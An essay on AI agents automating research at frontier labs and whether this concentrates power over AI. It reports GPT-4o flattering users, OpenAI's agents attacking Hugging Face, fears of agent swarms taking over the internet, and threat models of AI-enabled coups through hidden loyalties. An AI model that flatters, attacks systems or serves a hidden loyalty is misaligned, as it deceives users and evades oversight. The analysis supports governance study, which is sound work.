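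A small part of the staff probably directs most of this work. If daily use follows a log-normal distribution, as spending often does, the top tenth of researchers accounted for about two-thirds of the total in October. OpenAI describes the heaviest users as pulling further ahead, but the gap hasn't widened steadily. Use at the 90th percentile was about 12 times the median in August, 7 times in September and nearly 10 times in October.

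Agents still need a lot of help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In October, agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks of that length on their own, up from 13% in March. The rise is an imprecise measure of ability, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success in its September figures and staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. At a 35% success rate, an agent would complete three such tasks in a row on its own about 4% of the time (0.35³) if the outcomes were independent.

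### The six stages of research

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too general to track AI research. Epoch's version groups more than sixty tasks into six stages. The last column of the table below shows how a lab might go through these stages to make a model flatter its users less.

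| Stage | Work it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, continue or drop, and who gets computing power | Make flattery a priority and give a team chips to work on it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Propose a reward that penalises empty praise |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the scoring program and collect conversations |
| Run | Training, tests, hardware and serving | Train a small model with the new reward |
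| Analyse | Experiments and models' behaviour | Check whether the model has become needlessly harsh |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Report to the people planning the next release |

Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of it. OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, which gives little weight to decisions. Choosing a reward may take one sentence, while implementing that choice takes thousands of lines of code. Agents could therefore have more influence on a lab's direction than their share of planning text suggests.

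OpenAI also asked specialists where the key ideas behind its recent models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those working on safety and post-training, the phases after pretraining, credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Labs shape much of a model's behaviour in post-training, so people apparently still choose the objectives for that behaviour. But the specialists were judging their own importance, and may remember their own ideas better than an agent's.

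Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test of judgement. Staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked various Claude models for the next step. A separate model, which was shown how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

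### What lines of code and running time leave out

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't give the share of generated code that goes into use without human edits.

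Such definitions have caused confusion before. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a similar claim in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. Its leaders' figure of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code.

The increase in code per engineer is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level, so a figure of 45 times would mean a more than fivefold jump in one quarter. But the earlier figure is for code merged by a typical engineer, while the later one is an average across engineers, so a few very heavy users could explain part of the jump.

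Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation implies an even smaller gain. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents. This may be an underestimate, because people dislike losing colleagues and might have assumed they could use older agents instead, but it is far below 45.

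Epoch AI has tried to measure work instead of lines of code. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes its study of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, in which language models estimated how long each change would take an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors completed more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Agents made some days far more productive, but on most days the measured output was still within what one person could do in 24 hours without AI.

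Running time is no better as a measure of output, since an agent that spends eight hours repeating a mistake counts as a full agent-workday. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, or nearly six for each of its 5,300 employees. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays amount to about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Anthropic may use agents more heavily, but the two companies probably also count them differently.

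Anthropic now publishes an index based on how much of each task its models do. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

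### Why the remaining human work sets the pace

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the time. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k).

Suppose people spend 20% of a project's time deciding and checking, and agents do the other 80% ten times as fast. The project then takes 28% of its original time (0.2 + 0.08), so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only five times as fast. The human part grows from 20% of the original project to 71% of the shorter one.

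Anthropic's agents already write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and its staff have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected coming up with research ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought the hardest part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can easily produce large numbers of both.

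*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when some tasks still need people:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

Here L is the amount of human labour, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is ten times L when σ is 0 and 100 times L when σ is 0.5. In both cases, doubling the number of researchers would double the ceiling, so the number of people matters as long as α is below 1.

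### Dividing research among many workers

Automating every task would remove that ceiling, but another limit might remain. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a lab can use more researchers only if it can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. Two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Trammell's model limits effective research input to the scarcer of research labour and "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing and coordinating that labour.

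Some work has to happen in order. If five experiments each take ten days and each depends on the one before, they will take 50 days however many agents are available. Coordination is also difficult, because a million agents would need a million useful things to do and a way to learn from one another's results. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and need no training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may all pursue the same bad idea.

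What happens after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the supply of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as standard growth models predict. If it improves more slowly than the supply grows but faster than AI technology itself, progress still accelerates, though less sharply. If it improves more slowly still, automation might raise growth to a faster but steady rate. Nobody has good measurements of how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

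### Output per decision-maker

Consider a lab with 1,000 research staff, 20 of whom settle the main design choices. Count a human workday as one unit of useful work and an agent-workday as 0.2 units. With a agent-workdays for each human workday, daily output per decision-maker is

1,000 × (1 + 0.2a) / 20.

The 20 people and the 0.2 are invented. The 3.1 and 5.7 in the table are OpenAI's figures, and the 57 is a further tenfold rise from 5.7.

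| Agent-workdays per human workday | Total output | Output per decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 3.1 | 1,620 | 81 |
| 5.7 | 2,140 | 107 |
| 57 | 12,400 | 620 |

The same 20 people direct about twelve times as much work. With 5.7 agent-workdays per person, the lab could instead produce its original 1,000 units with 467 research staff.

Suppose that a decision-maker can properly judge only 100 units a day. The group reaches its limit at five agent-workdays per person, and in the last row the lab would need 124 decision-makers to keep up. If the lab insists on human judgement, more agent labour could therefore make the deciding group larger. Alternatively, the lab could ignore most of the results or let agents judge them, but the people in charge would then understand less of what they approved.

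### Fewer people directing far more work

Labs could end up needing fewer people, with those who remain directing much more work. A minority of OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, which is consistent with this outcome. Labs can also use their best models before customers get them. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink argues that early access and large budgets for running agents could increase the labs' lead.

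Fewer people could control frontier AI even if nobody loses a job. Trammell notes that AI agents doing research, unlike human researchers, would presumably not be tempted to leave and start a competitor. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI, so replacing staff with agents would remove one way expertise has spread. It would also weaken threats to resign like the one that brought Altman back in 2023. In an extreme case, a small group might use AI labour to seize power.

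But labs have not shrunk so far. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold while Claude took over most of its coding. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company hired more people because productivity had risen, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires.

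Anthropic thinks its future models may soon bring what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company does not expect that it could safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering changing the policy to keep humans in charge. Such a change could preserve human authority but leave it with very few people.

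### Cheap expertise for outsiders

In the other outcome, agents supply so much expertise that outsiders with enough computing power can catch up. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, which many university departments could afford. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

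Agents are also getting cheaper. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report from Epoch AI. At that rate, the AI that OpenAI's median researcher used each day in October would drop in cost from $2,400 to about $185 within a year. The best models that anyone can download are six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though the gap in research ability may be different.

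The labs would still have better agents than outsiders, and outsiders would need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint. Running agents also takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes OpenAI's July report that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

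Cheap expertise would therefore help most where computing power is already plentiful. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have large computing contracts with Anthropic, are much better placed to benefit than a university or a small country. A few more companies might then be able to build frontier models, and a small group of people at each would decide what to train them for.

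## From a small group of designers to power over global decisions

A small group could design every frontier model and still have little power over the world. The argument that design gives it such power needs three premises:

1. A small group of people decides how frontier models behave.
2. Those models affect a great many decisions around the world.
3. Everyone else can neither replace the group nor hold it to account.

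"The group" has to mean the same people throughout the argument. People who make the argument often mean researchers when they discuss design and companies when they discuss accountability. If a chief executive can overrule the researchers, the chief executive holds the power, however rare the researchers' skills are.

Influence over many decisions is also not necessarily power over them. Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects, so a company whose model changes millions of decisions in ways that nobody planned has influence but not power in his sense. It therefore matters how the models are supposed to produce power. Designers might influence people through a model's default behaviour, a few people might deliberately use AI to seize control, or people in general might lose influence to AI systems without anyone intending it.

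The premise about design is the easiest to assess from the evidence so far. It holds fairly well for behaviour that a lab deliberately trains, such as refusing certain requests, but is much weaker for the opinions and mistakes that rival models share. Some of these may come from training text that nobody at a lab wrote.

### From one reward to half a billion users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how one team's choice can reach the public. OpenAI added an extra reward based on users' ratings, and the updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's account, the update did well in standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

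The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Even a weak effect on each person can add up at this scale. Suppose a product has a billion users, 1% of them ask it about an important decision each week, and an update to its manner changes 1% of those decisions. That would be 100,000 decisions a week. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real update.

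Users can ignore a model's advice, change its settings or switch to a rival, but people often keep whatever they start with. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 86% of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% when they had to sign up. A chatbot's advice is easier to ignore than a pension deduction, so a model's defaults probably have a smaller effect.

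Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it. The study covered one topic and used a deliberately one-sided assistant, so it shows that such influence is possible but not how common it is.

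The GPT-4o case is weak evidence of power in Russell's sense. OpenAI wanted a model that people would like, not one that praised bad plans, and it reversed the change within days, partly because of public complaints. A subtler default could last much longer because users would have nothing obvious to complain about. A company could also deliberately choose such a default to shift people's opinions, though its own staff or outside researchers might expose it.

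### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a different objection to the premise about scale. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption happens only as fast as human institutions change. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

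Those figures are more than two years old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with demand growing fastest for coding and for agents. This growth makes slow adoption in software unlikely, but it is weak evidence about courts or hospitals, where rules and liability slow adoption.

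A model's defaults can also influence decisions before any institution adopts the model. A judge or a minister can ask a chatbot for advice at home, years before the court or the ministry buys a system. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the idea that AI will soon run institutions than against the idea that it already influences the people in them.

### Whether users can leave or appeal

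Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service matters for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. Marciniak does not treat a company's size as wrongful in itself.

The condition of opacity holds for an ordinary chatbot user, since no lab publishes how much weight it gives each reward. Review is also weak, because a user can complain but can't appeal against a training objective. But the user can switch providers in a few minutes. Switching is much harder for a hospital or bank that has fitted its data, security checks and staff training to one company's system. Marciniak adds that competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so switching between them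 may change less than it seems to.

Governments have far more leverage than users. China's government already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and the US government could legislate too. How accountable developers are to these two governments therefore depends on what the governments choose to require. Most other governments have much less power to hold developers accountable.

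### Expertise or computing power

Another objection is that whoever owns the chips holds the real power. Akimitsu calculated the concentration index for each layer of the AI supply chain and found that the model layer was the least concentrated.

| Layer | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
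| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The index of 1,150 for models looks low. It means every provider has less than 34% of use, because a 34% share alone would add 34², or 1,156, to the index. ChatGPT's share would probably be above 34% in a count of ordinary chatbot users. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the index for models near the 10,000 for chip-printing machines, which all come from the Dutch company ASML.

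Suppliers' power, though, is mostly to permit or prevent training. ASML can refuse to sell a machine, and a cloud company can end a contract, but neither can make a model more candid about a weak business plan. Whoever controls the rewards can do that, because they decide what the training produces. Akimitsu's table is therefore good evidence about who could stop frontier AI but poor evidence about who shapes it.

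Chips alone also don't produce a leading model. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI rented. Yet Meta was still trying to catch up, partly by offering researchers enormous pay packages. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

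The same deal shows how much a lab depends on capital. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Anthropic rents largely from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor. The five best-resourced American labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so for now a newcomer with money could find chips elsewhere, though that may change. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%, and if their computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have around 80% within five years.

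Owners of capital also employ the researchers, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way researchers can influence AI companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, but the mechanism is believable, because companies that compete for scarce recruits have to care what those recruits want. It depends on many recruits agreeing, so it wouldn't help a single researcher who disliked a particular reward.

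### Leaks and open models

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave a lab, as some did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Several companies also publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and Epoch AI describes these open models as not too far behind the closed ones in quality. One group is therefore unlikely to be able to keep frontier AI to itself for long.

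But a leak usually creates another small group. Users who switch from ChatGPT to a DeepSeek model get defaults chosen in Hangzhou instead of San Francisco. People with the right skills can retrain an open model to suit themselves, which spreads authority, though most users won't. A company also can't withdraw a faulty open model that people have already copied, so open models lack a safeguard that worked in April 2025.

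### Countries without a frontier lab

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how this concentration of AI development affects Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. Companies in richer countries build models from data that often under-represents people elsewhere, and these models become standards that other countries have to use whether or not they suit local needs. Talented people move to where the labs are, which weakens the capacity of the places they leave to build alternatives. The governments and companies that are ahead in AI also take the leading role in writing its rules.

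Their evidence is stronger on exclusion from building AI than on its effects. They report that 42% of top-tier AI researchers work abroad, but this covers migrants from every country, including Europeans in California, so it doesn't measure what poorer countries lose. They also report that 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide. That is a serious barrier to developing AI, but it also means that most Africans can't yet use a chatbot directly. A model's defaults would reach them mainly through the governments, banks and employers that use it.

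The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a non-binding AI strategy in July 2024. Unlike the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by how risky they are, the strategy groups risks by type and includes damage to the environment and to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge. By July 2025, 13 African countries had national strategies or draft policies, and bills were before parliament in Nigeria and Kenya. Okolo and Raji criticise the Nigerian bill for lacking detailed legal and technical requirements.

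A law only works on a foreign company if the company wants to stay in the market. The European Union can impose rules on American labs because they would lose a lot by leaving. Nigeria alone probably can't, though a common African rule might do better. Okolo and Raji see a further problem in Europe's success, because other countries are pressured into copying European rules that don't fit their circumstances.

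A country without a frontier lab can still have influence. The Netherlands has no such lab, but it is home to ASML, an essential supplier. The "Global Majority" is also not the same as the group of countries without a lab, because Okolo and Raji's definition includes China, which they treat as an exception. Countries with no lab, no essential supplier and no large market have the least say.

### Seizing power with AI labour

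*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power. Anyone trying to take over a country has always needed the cooperation of people such as soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI systems could do the work of such people, a would-be ruler would no longer need their consent.

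A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that a plot needs k people and that each has a probability q of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)^k.

If each participant independently has a 2% chance of revealing a plot, one that needs 200 people has about a 1.8% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about an 82% chance. AI could therefore make secrecy much more likely without replacing everyone involved.

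Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make a coup easier. AI systems might obey an institution's leaders rather than its rules. Someone might give models a hidden loyalty, so that they appear to serve everyone while favouring one person or group. And a few people might have sole access to the most powerful capabilities. To prevent this, they recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to strong capabilities among several parties.

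The most obvious objection is that labs don't command armies. Davidson and colleagues accept that heads of state could be as dangerous as heads of companies, and a president with obedient AI systems would start with far more authority than a chief executive. The argument therefore depends less on how few designers there are. A model built by 10,000 people is as useful to a usurper as one built by 100, if it obeys. The number of labs matters more, because sole access is hard to keep when several rivals are a few months behind.

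Another objection is that a model could refuse to help. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse such help even to Anthropic. This could restore part of the old safeguard, but only if the training worked, and whoever controls the training could remove the rule. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the case for taking the risk seriously rests on reasoning about what future systems could do.

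### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people can lose power even if nobody seeks it. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and willing to cooperate.

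AI could weaken both. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income pays for work. If companies replace workers with AI, households have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what households want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In culture, harmful ideas have always depended on human followers, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas could remove that limit.

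Each change makes the others harder to resist. If voters tried to protect jobs, for example, the companies that gain from automation could use their profits to influence policy and public opinion. Firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even as they grow richer, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent this.

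Competition would put the designers under the same pressure, because a lab that insists on human judgement would fall behind one that lets agents decide. On this account, the designers are losing power along with everyone else. Doubling their number, or moving half of them to Lagos, would do little to prevent that.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The link between taxes and representation is also looser than Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests. Many oil states give their citizens little say, which fits the argument, but Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, has stayed one with large oil revenues. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change in state revenue if they exist beforehand, but it doesn't show that they would survive the replacement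 of nearly all human work.

### Whether a small group is easier to coordinate

Concentration could also make it easier to stop frontier AI if it became too dangerous, since a few people might be able to arrange this with a few phone calls. Four companies have six pairs that need to trust each other, whereas 20 companies have 190.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside each lab, then setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

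Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support on the same day. The heads of 20 companies would be unlikely to do that. But the three men had agreed to very little. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September the White House produced a more formal one-page accord, signed by President Trump and six technology executives. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee this. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable, and that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended without signing. None of the four commitments limits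 the speed of development. The companies apparently found audits easy to agree on because audits put each of them at little disadvantage to its rivals.

Amodei wanted help from the US and Chinese governments, but both were hostile to a slowdown. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The state newspaper China Daily objected that a global framework without China "is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. With so few companies, an agreement among them is easier, but the rivalry between their governments remains.

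Some critics opposed any agreement between the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. He had written that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time without losing their commercial advantage, and a rival who was behind would object to that. The best reply is that Amodei also asked for outside evaluators and government involvement, and that Anthropic accepted the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

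### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

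The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They date the coordination to July and cite the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence of a conspiracy, although the employees had mentioned competitive pressure as a reason for the government to help.

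The case may depend on whether there was an agreement. American courts don't treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of one, and four executives who praise an essay in public haven't necessarily promised each other anything. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors couldn't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition was dangerous.

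Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both may be right about different things, since sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next model. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a decision by one company, which the plaintiffs say they accept.

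The suit shows a problem with counting concentration as an advantage. If four companies could easily agree to be careful, they could just as easily agree to raise prices or shut out a newcomer, and outsiders can't readily tell which they are doing. A government can solve this by setting the limits itself. Having few companies would help there too, because the government would have few sites to inspect, though a handful of rich companies can also put a lot of pressure on their regulators.

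### Physicists in the 1940s

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* compares the dispute over the slowdown to the one between Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb, and President Truman. Alberto writes that technology is power, but no match for power itself. The history supports this quite well. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it did not reach him before the attack. In 1949 a committee led by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

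The physicists also tried to coordinate, but even such a small profession couldn't keep its fission research secret from rivals who had strong reasons to look for it. Early in 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on nuclear fission, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists did agree to withhold papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

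Building the atomic bomb also required capital. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed it, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while more than 80% went to the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. A country that stole the design still had to build the plants, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it.

The heads of frontier labs also have more formal authority over their product than Oppenheimer had over the atomic bomb. The US government owned the laboratories, the materials and the bombs, so Truman could overrule the physicists by giving an order. Today private companies own and sell the models, and a president who wanted to change a training objective would need a law, a contract or a lot of persuasion.

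AI designers differ most from the atomic scientists in how their values affect what they build. The opinions of the people who write a model's behaviour document or choose its rewards can affect what it tells hundreds of millions of people, whereas Szilard's opinions made no difference to how a bomb exploded. The designers' opinions have this effect every day, without anyone in government having to decide to use the model.
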